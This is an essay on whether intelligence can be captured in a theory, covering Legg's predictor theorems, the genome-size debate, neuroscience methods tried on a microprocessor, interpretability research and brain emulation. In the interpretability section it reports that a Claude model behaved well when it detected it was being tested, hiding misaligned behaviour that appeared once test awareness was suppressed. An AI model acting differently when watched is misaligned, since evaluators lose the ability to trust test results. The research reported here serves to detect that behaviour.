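A predictor, in Legg's sense, is a program that reads the bits so far and predicts the next one. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. Legg allowed unlimited time, memory and data. Under these conditions, a simple predictor can learn some very complicated sequences. If a sequence starts with a million coin flips and continues with zeros forever, the program "always predict 0" learns it, even though the shortest program that prints the sequence is about a million bits long.

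Learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity is another matter. Suppose a predictor *p* learns every sequence that some program of at most *n* bits can print. Legg proved that

$$K(p) > n - c$$

where *K*(*p*) is the program length of *p* itself and *c* is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on *n* or *p*. To learn every sequence with a program of up to a billion bits, a predictor must itself be about a billion bits long.

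The proof constructs a sequence that *p* always gets wrong. The first bit is the opposite of what *p* predicts with no data, and each later bit is the opposite of what *p* predicts from the bits before it. A program for this sequence needs only *p* and a short instruction to flip each output, so the sequence's complexity is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*. Since *p* is wrong at every step, it does not learn the sequence. But by assumption *p* learns every sequence of complexity *n* or less, so this one must have a complexity above *n*. Therefore *K*(*p*) + *c* is greater than *n*.

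One simple predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. If each bit of a sequence is the opposite of the predictor's guess, the first bit is 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, and then it guesses 0, so the next bit is 1. The result is 101010…, which a child could continue.

A programmer could patch the predictor by adding a second rule, "reverse the last bit", and following whichever rule has made fewer mistakes so far. The patched version learns 101010…, but the same construction defeats it.

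| Predictor (first prediction 0) | Sequence it always gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last bit | 10101010… |
| Reverse the last bit | 11111111… |
| Use whichever rule has made fewer mistakes; if tied, repeat | 10011001… |

The programmer can keep adding rules, but each one makes the predictor longer, and there is always another sequence that the predictor cannot learn and that is about as complex as the predictor itself.

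Legg also showed that predictors close to this minimum length exist. Let *h* be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that go on printing forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have printed one bit more than the data so far, then uses one whose output matches the data. With enough data, this picks out the right sequence. The instructions would fit on a page, and *h* makes up almost all of the predictor's length. For *n* = 1,000, *h* can have about 300 digits. No general procedure can compute *h*. If one could, a predictor could use it to compute *h* and be short, which the theorem rules out. The theorem therefore does not show that a powerful predictor needs an elaborate design or a great store of facts, because a simple idea and one number that nobody can work out would be complex enough.

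### What nobody can prove about powerful predictors

Legg's second result is about proving that a predictor works. For every *n*, infinitely many statements of the form "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*" are true. Legg proved that for any consistent set of axioms rich enough to express such statements, there is a value of *n* above which the axioms cannot prove any of them.

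Suppose they could do so for *n* = one billion. Someone could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that establishes the statement for some predictor, and prints that predictor. This program would be short, because it needs only a fixed amount of code for the axioms and the search, plus about 30 bits for the number one billion. But it would be a short description of a predictor whose shortest description must be about a billion bits long. That is impossible, so the search never finds a proof. Legg modeled this argument on Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

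Legg put the threshold at around *n* = 1,000 bits, or about two lines of text, for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language. He concluded that work on very general prediction must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". Four years later he co-founded DeepMind, which has relied heavily on experiment.

The result rules out a kind of guarantee that nobody has for the human brain either. It does not prevent anyone from finding a powerful predictor by trial and error, or from testing it.

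### Whether the world is as hard as the theorem allows

People cannot learn to predict every simple sequence. The random-number generator in an ordinary programming language is a short program, but its output looks random to anyone who does not know how it works. If the brain is computable, Legg's construction applies to it too, and there is a sequence about as complex as a person's brain whose every term that person would predict wrongly. So the theorem rules out a short, computable theory of an ability well beyond human intelligence, and human-level AI does not need that ability.

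Legg's paper gives another reason to doubt that the theorem applies to everyday life. Every sequence that requires a complex predictor takes extraordinarily long to generate. If some program can print the first *n* bits of a sequence in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, for all *n* beyond some point, then one short, fixed predictor learns the sequence. For 100 bits, the limit is about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, which would take a computer 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. The patterns people meet presumably come from faster processes.

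The short predictor is even slower. To predict the 101st bit, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2<sup>101</sup> steps each, or more than 10<sup>60</sup> steps in all. Like AIXI, it is a short theory that takes too long to run.

Legg suggested that a realistic analysis would limit the time available to both the predictor and whatever generates the sequence, but this is much harder. His construction still works if both have to be fast, because flipping the predicted bit adds almost no time to the predictor's own calculations. However, something in the world would have to reproduce those calculations and then do the opposite of what was predicted. An opponent at rock-paper-scissors who had a copy of the predictor could do this, but the weather doesn't.

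That leaves open whether the regularities people care about have a theory that is both short and fast. Some researchers think such a theory exists. In *The SP Theory of Intelligence as a Foundation*, Wolff (2016) proposes that perception, language and reasoning all work by compressing information, which his system does by finding and merging matching patterns. He thinks the central concept could be the "double helix" of intelligence. His program is less than 500 kilobytes, so it easily passes von Neumann's reading test. In one demonstration, it parses the phrase "two kittens play" despite a missing letter, a wrong letter and an extra one. However, the 2016 version could handle only one-dimensional patterns, and a demonstration on three words is weak evidence that the theory covers human intelligence.

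### The complexity brake and the size of the genome

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in a magazine article that human-level AI was a long way off. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human capabilities by about 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought the software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from creating an equivalent from scratch, and they considered all three unlikely by that date.

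Their main reason was that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more they find that needs explaining, which they called the "complexity brake." The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their observation that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. In physics, by contrast, a few laws have often replaced a long list of facts. As AI Impacts points out, however, Allen did not measure the rate of progress, so it is hard to tell from his argument whether slow progress would still be enough by 2045.

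*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of Kurzweil's reply. The brain grows from the genome, he argued, so its design cannot contain more information than the genome does. He had worked out the numbers a year earlier:

1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits.
2. This is 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million.
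3. Much of the genome is repetition, and compression without any loss brings it down to about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

His figures have varied. In *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, he puts the useful part of the whole genome at 23 million bytes, which he says is less than Microsoft Word.

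A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. There are about 100 trillion of them, and it takes 37 bits to specify which of some 86 billion neurons a connection leads to, so the list would fill about 460 trillion bytes. At 250 words a minute, someone could read 25 million bytes of text in about 280 hours, but the list would take them more than half a million years. Kurzweil attributes the difference to redundancy. In his view, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats a pattern-recognising unit about a billion times, and the genome specifies processes that start out random and then organise themselves.

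The biologist P. Z. Myers had already attacked the arithmetic in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He argued that the genome supplies molecular tools, not a program for a brain, and that a brain develops as cells use those tools in response to one another and their surroundings. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) adds that no brain exists before this interaction with an environment, and that the environment contributes information of its own. Kurzweil accepts that experience adds a lot of information, but replies that the same is true of AI systems. He also agrees with Myers that nobody could work out how the brain functions by reading the genome.

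Kurzweil's argument holds up fairly well as a claim about program length. A description of the genome, a fertilised egg, the conditions in the womb and the laws of physics would in principle be enough to grow a newborn brain, apart from the effects of chance, and the parts besides the genome might not be very long. But a short program can be a poor explanation. The sequence of a protein with 300 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, takes only about 1,300 bits to write down, yet for decades biologists could read such sequences without being able to predict the protein's shape. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict many of these shapes from known examples, although nobody had found the clean theory that Marr doubted existed.

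Someone who wanted to get from the genome to a working mind would have to simulate the growth of a brain molecule by molecule, or know a shortcut. A theory that people could use to build human-level AI would be such a shortcut. The genome's length does not limit the theory's length, because a program that runs quickly may have to be much longer than the shortest program that does the same job.

Both sides of the 2011 dispute assumed that people would have to understand human intelligence before they could build human-level AI. Allen wrote that the software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Engadget's *We don't understand AI because we don't understand intelligence* quotes Kurzweil saying much the same in 2006 about the need to understand the brain's "principles of operation". Engineers have since trained language models without that understanding.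 The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but it has held back AI much less than Allen and Greaves expected.

### Whether a mind can understand itself

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the obstacle was logical. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on psychology, he treated explaining as a form of classifying, in which a mind sorts events into kinds and models how the kinds are related. He argued that a system that classifies things must be more complex than those things. For example, an object with ten yes-or-no features is one of 1,024 possible kinds, and a sorter that tells them all apart needs 1,024 different responses. Hayek concluded that a brain can't explain itself completely, because it would have to be more complex than it is.

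Hayek did not think this made psychology hopeless, because he distinguished explaining the principle of something from explaining it in detail. Darwin's theory explains how species arise, but nobody can use it to predict which species will exist in ten million years. Similarly, Hayek thought people could understand the principle on which the brain works but could never explain every particular thought. Someone building an intelligent machine needs more than a loose principle, but does not need to predict each of the machine's thoughts. So even if Hayek's argument is sound, a theory detailed enough to build from could still be possible.

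In *Emotional control* (2011), the physicist Claudius Gros describes a similar idea, the "complexity conundrum", that every mind, biological or artificial, may be too simple to understand the machinery that produces it. Gros admits this is handwaving. He adds that even if it is true, people might still reach human-level AI by trial and error, or by copying the brain through brute force.

One reply to Hayek is that people do not have to keep an explanation in their heads. Turing's universal machine can imitate a machine twice its size, because the description of the larger machine is on the tape. Mathematicians likewise use paper to check proofs far too long for anyone to remember. If we count the complexity of the brain and its notebooks together, explaining the brain no longer requires it to be more complex than itself.

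People can also divide up the work. Discover's *Can We Grasp The Brain's Complexity?* quotes a hope expressed in a neuroscience paper, that an "army of brains" may come closer to understanding the brain where one brain fails. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but a team can build one because an engineer can design the brakes without knowing much about the radio. Dividing the work would help less with a brain of Marr's Type 2, in which no process makes sense apart from the others.

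Von Neumann answered the logical worry more directly in his lecture. He began with an intuition much like Hayek's, that machines should only be able to build things simpler than themselves, because a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and the equipment to carry out that description. Yet living things reproduce without getting simpler. He resolved the conflict with a design in three parts. One part builds whatever a set of instructions describes, another copies the instructions, and a controller runs the two in turn. If the instructions describe all three parts, the controller has a new machine built, has the instructions copied, and puts the copy into the new machine, which is then identical to the old one. Because the machine copies the instructions without interpreting them, they do not need to contain a description of themselves, which would lead to an endless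 series of descriptions within descriptions.

A system can therefore contain a complete description of its own machinery without understanding it, as a cell does when it copies its DNA and divides. McCulloch, who was in the audience, envied von Neumann for starting with a blueprint, because psychiatrists had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine".

### Problems beyond human grasp

Notebooks and colleagues do not help if people lack the necessary concepts. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction, and a thousand cooperating rats would do no better. Human minds are biological organs too, so they presumably also have limits. Chomsky suspects that the ordinary use of language is one of these mysteries.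 People constantly say new things that suit their situation but are not forced by it. He doubts that science has made any progress in explaining how they choose what to say.

The philosopher Colin McGinn made a related argument about consciousness in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it can never form the concepts needed to grasp that theory. People know their experiences through introspection and their neurons through studying the brain. Neither method gives access to both, and McGinn concludes that people cannot form the concept that would connect the two. He believes that an entirely natural property of the brain produces consciousness, so he does not hold the mystical view. His argument does not apply directly to intelligence as judged by behaviour, because people can observe behaviour from outside.

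Chomsky's argument is more relevant, because choosing what to say is part of intelligence. The argument makes it likely that some truths are beyond people, but it gives no way of telling which. Physicists have learned to work with quantum mechanics, which nobody finds intuitive. People can also state the question about language and test proposed answers, whereas rats cannot ask what rule the prime-number maze follows. This is some reason for hope, though many well-stated questions have gone unanswered for centuries.

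In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that scientists can explain specialised systems, such as early vision, because each one uses a limited range of information. He doubted that they could explain how people decide what to believe, since anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant. For example, a doctor who hears that a patient with stomach pains has taken up pottery may suspect lead in the glazes. A program that checked only a fixed list of questions would miss this, while one that compared every belief with every other would be very slow, because a million beliefs make about 500 billion pairs.

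Fodor's later book, *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), adds that people prefer simpler explanations, and that how much an idea simplifies a set of beliefs depends on the whole set. A computer that works on one small piece of a sentence at a time has no obvious way to take the whole set into account. Fodor concluded that the standard computational theory of mind covers only part of the mind, but he did not conclude that the rest is nonphysical.

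Solomonoff's rule defines simplicity for an entire body of data, though nobody can compute it exactly. Human-level AI would not have to, because people are not perfect at this either, and many doctors would never think to ask about the pottery. Large language models often make such connections between distant subjects. So a machine can do at least some of what Fodor found hard to explain, but the engineers who trained these models did not write down how to do it.

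## Whether taking a working system apart yields a theory of it

Brains and language models already work, so instead of inventing a theory of intelligence from nothing, researchers could take one of these systems apart and try to work out a theory from it. They can test their methods on a system whose workings people already understand, or on one in which they can measure every part.

### Turing's challenge

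In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-digit number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the output for a number they had not yet tried, and he doubted that even a thousand years would be enough.

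A questioner who got one reply every two seconds would have about 16 billion replies after a thousand years. That would cover fewer than two in a million of the 10 million billion possible questions, and a complete table would take more than 600 million years. The questioner would have to find the rule instead. But a short program can scramble digits so thoroughly that similar numbers get unrelated replies, and designers of modern ciphers rely on this.

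Turing was answering people who thought human behaviour follows no laws because nobody has found any. His program followed an exact rule, but an observer would not have found it. Later writers drew the stronger conclusion, called Turing's Wager, that nobody could work out a detailed mathematical model of the brain in any reasonable time. Turing's example supports this conclusion less well. People tend to react similarly to similar situations, which gives psychologists patterns to study. Turing's questioner also could not look inside the machine. Anyone who could print out its storage would have the program and could predict every reply by running it.

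### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a system that could be taken apart completely, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I and Commodore 64 computers used this chip, and early Atari consoles used an almost identical one. Other engineers had dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. They then built a simulation accurate enough to run Atari games.

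Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulated chip for ten seconds each. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They analysed the data with standard methods from neuroscience, treating the chip as an animal and the games as its behaviour.

They also knew what a good explanation of the chip would include. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. For example, it may send the numbers held in two registers, which are small memory stores, to a circuit that adds them. It then fetches the next instruction. Computer science undergraduates learn this, and a good method should lead a researcher towards it.

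Neurologists often infer what a brain region does from what patients lose when a stroke damages it. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Of the roughly 3,500 transistors, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one.

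None of those 186 transistors has a special connection with Donkey Kong, even those that affect only that game. Each does a small part of some simple job, such as adding two digits. It may affect only one game because the other two can start up without that job. With a fourth game, the list could look quite different.

Next, Jonas and Kording looked at individual transistors, counting each switch from off to on as a "spike", like the firing of a neuron. A few transistors spiked at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. None of the five examples they show has any direct role in setting brightness, though a neuroscientist who found neurons like this might take them for brightness detectors. Jonas and Kording think the link between spiking and brightness probably came from differences between stages of the game.

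Their recordings of groups of transistors looked surprisingly like recordings from brains. Average activity in each region of the chip had rhythms. Some neuroscientists think such rhythms in the brain are a clue to how its regions communicate, but in the chip they are a by-product of the computation. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were only weakly correlated, but the group was far more coordinated than if the transistors had been independent. Real neurons show the same pattern, and researchers often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but the chip produced it with very simple interactions.

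Another method, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another region's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past can predict. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who did not already know the chip could not have told which result to trust.

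Two analyses came closer to the truth. One sorted the transistors in part of the chip into types by their connections, and some of the types matched real roles, such as storing a value. The other reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, which synchronizes its parts, and another followed switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are correct, but someone who knew only that the chip has a clock and uses memory would still not know how it runs a program.

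### Whether the chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains. Brains work with continuous quantities, run much more slowly than chips, and do far more at once. A typical neuron has thousands of inputs or more, while a transistor has three terminals. They also grant that parts of a mammal's brain are in many ways more specialised than parts of the chip, so damage to a brain region might be more informative than damage to a transistor.

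In other ways, the chip should be easier to understand than a brain. It has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It does the same thing every time, and experimenters can change any part of it. Jonas and Kording therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

The experiment did not show these methods at their best, though. It covered only the start of three games, and nobody was playing, because the simulation was too slow. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one ability, and Jonas and Kording would have learned more from their damage experiment if they had made the chip repeat the same addition. They suggest other improvements, such as methods for finding layers of organisation or comparing several chips.

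They thought better theories would have been the most obvious help. Someone who already suspects that a chip contains adding circuits can look for them. So anyone who hopes to get a theory from the data may need part of that theory before they can see what the data contain.

In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2018), the computer scientist Andreas Schierwagen raises a more basic objection, that taking a system apart helps only if its parts behave much the same separately as together. Herbert Simon called this property near-decomposability. Over short periods, each part of such a system works almost independently. Over longer ones, it depends on the others only through their combined behavior, much as a shop depends on a town's total spending. Schierwagen argues that brains lack this property because their parts evolved together and interact strongly. Brain functions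 may be spread over many places, and a single place may serve several of them. He concludes that scientists must stop assuming they can understand and duplicate a mind by taking it apart.

That goes further than his argument supports. By his own account, separability is a matter of degree, so some abilities could be separable even if the whole brain is not. The danger is real, and it is close to what Marr feared about problems that have only a Type 2 theory. But researchers have to find out whether a system that nobody designed has separable parts, and trained neural networks are a good place to look.

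### A small network that researchers explained completely

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, so nobody designs the procedure that the network follows. But anyone who has the network can read every weight and record every neuron's output. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the procedure from this information.

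A classic success in taking a network apart involved one that added numbers on a dial with 113 positions, on which 112 + 1 is 0. During training, the network showed "grokking": for a long time it seemed only to memorise its examples, then it suddenly began to get new ones right. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. A network usually becomes simpler inside during grokking, as if a compact rule were replacing a long list of memorised answers.

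Neel Nanda and colleagues found the rule in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network treats each number as a rotation. To add *a* and *b*, it combines the two rotations, and for each possible answer *c* it checks how close turning back by *c* comes to the starting point. The score for *c* is roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

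where *k* is the speed of the rotation and the sum covers a handful of speeds.

For 100 + 50, the total is 150, and subtracting one full turn of 113 leaves the right answer, 37. When *c* = 37, the bracket is 113, which is a whole number of turns at any speed, so each cosine has its highest value, 1. For the wrong answer 38, the bracket is 112. At speed 1 the cosine is still 0.998, so 38 scores almost as high as 37, but at speed 50 the cosine is −0.94. The network separates the right answer from its neighbours by adding up the cosines at several speeds.

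Nanda and colleagues found these rotations in the network's weights and in the activity of its neurons. Removing the rotation speeds the network relied on made it do much worse, while removing the others did no harm. A programmer could now write the procedure by hand, without training a network. The researchers had therefore recovered a theory of one very small ability, detailed enough to build from, from a system that nobody had designed to be understood.

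It helped the researchers a lot that they knew exactly what the network computed and that the mathematics of rotation was already well established. Nobody can give a top-level description of what a language model computes, beyond saying that it predicts text.

### How much of a language model anyone can explain

Researchers who examined the insides of language models soon found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In an earlier image network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. Each item, or "feature", ideally stands for one thing.

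Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature activated on pictures of the bridge and on descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest activations were all for that bridge. When researchers held its activation at ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model does and doesn't just happen to activate when the bridge appears in the input.

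An explanation also has to show how features lead to an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of these paths in a language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to Sacramento. They said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they saw only a small fraction of the mechanism.

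A stricter test is to write down an explanation of when each feature is active, replace the real activity with what the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still works as well. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the strongest measures of this general kind give every existing method "a score of precisely zero". Researchers use weaker measures so that they can see any progress.

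Newer figures look much better, but they measure something else. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that better tools and better network designs account for the change, and that many apparently unrelated jobs are related. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

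He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what someone counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes a Goodfire result that further supports it. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity in a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so the model's predictions at any moment depend mostly on relatively few neurons. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether this holds for those companies' private models.

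If Cammarata is right, researchers may no longer need to untangle a network before studying it, which would be a big step. But knowing what each part does is different from knowing the procedure the parts carry out together. Jonas and Kording knew exactly what every transistor did, but their analyses did not reveal how the chip ran a program.

### Full explanations and useful ones

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that over the previous year it had dropped explaining whole networks as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by progress on full reverse-engineering, including its own. Sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activity only approximately, and the error shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may take over its function, so the experiment does not cleanly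 show what the disabled part did. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

The team prefers to start from a practical problem and test whether an explanation helps to solve it. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not want. The rate had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at detecting tests and behaved well when it detected one. Researchers compared its internal activity on a single pair of prompts, found a direction in that activity associated with detecting tests, and subtracted it. The rate rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of the model's internal workings, but enough to find out that the test results were misleading.

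Gao still wants full explanations. He argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, especially in future systems unlike today's. He also sees progress. In 2022, the explanation of one simple language behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did this in small models they had trained to have few connections. Gao hopes to work up from these models to an interpretable GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

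A commenter replying to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone could ever finish interpreting a capable model. Such a model takes in more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up one piece at a time does not fully solve this, because being certain of one answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. This is a strong objection to complete certainty about a model's behaviour, but as with Hayek's argument, someone building a new system could manage without that certainty.

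Anthropic, which had also pursued full understanding, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Its team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. The company also has to investigate real incidents, including cyber exploits against people and systems. Both reasons for urgency would apply even if a full explanation were possible.

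Some newer tools translate a model's internal state into words instead of tracing each step of its computation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in text and another to rebuild the state from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the state, not directly for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

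Single neurons can also be used to detect harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. These findings are valuable to anyone deciding whether to trust a model, but they don't explain how to write one.

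### What full access gives

Someone with full access to a system can run exact copies of it, change any part, and test any proposed explanation. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a human brain. But someone with full access still has to find the explanation, and a short one may not exist.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) propose that a useful explanation would let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it. Building human-level AI from a theory would require an explanation of this kind. The modular-addition procedure meets this standard. Nobody has come close to meeting it for a network that recognises everyday objects, even though the code that trains one can take fewer than 100 lines.

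Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the difference lies in the task. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No similarly short set of rules is known for Go, and general intelligence should be even harder to reduce to a few rules, because a person can learn Go and much else. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. No principle implies these facts, so any system that knows as much as a person must learn them or have them built in.

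But a theory of intelligence does not have to include facts about balloons. A programmer could write the general procedure and supply the facts separately, as Lenat tried to do with Cyc. To get that procedure from the network, someone would have to separate it from the facts the network stores. Researchers can now locate many of the facts a language model stores and follow a few short chains of reasoning, but they have not extracted a general reasoning procedure that still works once the facts are removed.

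## Copying a brain without a theory of how it thinks

Whole brain emulation is the most developed plan for copying a brain. Researchers would scan one particular brain in great detail and build software that behaves as that brain would have behaved. The copy would contain both the brain's reasoning procedure and the facts stored in it, so researchers would not have to separate the two. If the brain came from a capable adult and the copy were good enough, the software would be human-level AI, though its makers might have no idea how it thinks.

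### Knowing the parts but not the whole

Sandberg and Bostrom worked out the plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a 2007 workshop at Oxford. They argued that it requires two kinds of knowledge. One is a database of the brain's parts, including the shape of each neuron and the size and type of each synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. The other is a set of local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment in response to its neighbours. Neither includes the reason a piece of the cortex is laid out as it is. In their view, scientists could learn everything about the parts and their interactions and still not understand how these produce intelligence.

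Rhythmic firing may help a brain bind separate features into one concept. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons and connections will produce them, even if the modeller has never heard of them. Engineers had some success with this approach when they copied a microprocessor from photographs and the copy ran Atari games. But they already knew how a transistor behaves, and nobody knows as much about neurons.

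The copy has to reproduce what goes on inside the brain, not just its outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it is only a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

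Even a very good emulation would not do exactly what the original brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences between copy and original will grow. Real brains are also noisy, yet people think sensibly, so Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the copy stay within the range of what the original might have done with the same noise.

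### Moravec's trade-off

The less a builder knows about how the brain works, the bigger the computer they need, as the roboticist Hans Moravec explained in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000). With good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, a programmer could imitate a brain neuron by neuron without inventing anything clever. A programmer who replaces each group of a few hundred neurons with a short routine needs less computing, but has to work out what the group does and how to do it efficiently. A still more abstract program might run on an ordinary computer, but Moravec thought devising it might be "superhumanly difficult".

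Moravec (1998) had used the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, to estimate the computing needed for the middle option. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs take about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina would therefore take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

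Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that modelling a mouse brain neuron by neuron takes about 100 trillion operations a second, with each neuron taking 300,000 to 4 million. Moravec thought the same total would be enough to match a person, if the computer used clever routines instead of modelling each neuron. At the mouse rate, modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take roughly 260 to 3,400 times Moravec's total.

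A model can also go into more detail than whole neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, of which these are the most relevant.

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1 | What each part of the mind computes, as in symbolic AI |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | The spikes of each neuron (its brief electrical pulses) and the state of its synapses |
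| 5 | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of signalling and other chemicals |
| 8 | Also proteins, and how they combine |
| 10 | Also the position of each molecule |

Models towards the top of the table require more understanding and less computing power. Basic mechanics is well understood, so modelling molecules requires little new science but enormous computing power. Most workshop participants expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about abstract models, and two thought the first emulations might need some elements from level 8 or 9.

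Moravec expected human-level AI to come first from robots that gained abilities step by step, as animals did in evolution, rather than from brain emulation. He cited a rule from Valentino Braitenberg, who studied small nervous systems, that it is usually easier to design a circuit that behaves in a certain way than to describe how an existing circuit does it. People who had copied a brain they did not understand would find it hard to improve the copy.

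### From a living brain to a running model

The work begins with recording a living brain. Most large recordings use calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active. This method can record about a million neurons in a mouse, but it often takes only 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but only in hundreds or a few thousand neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons.

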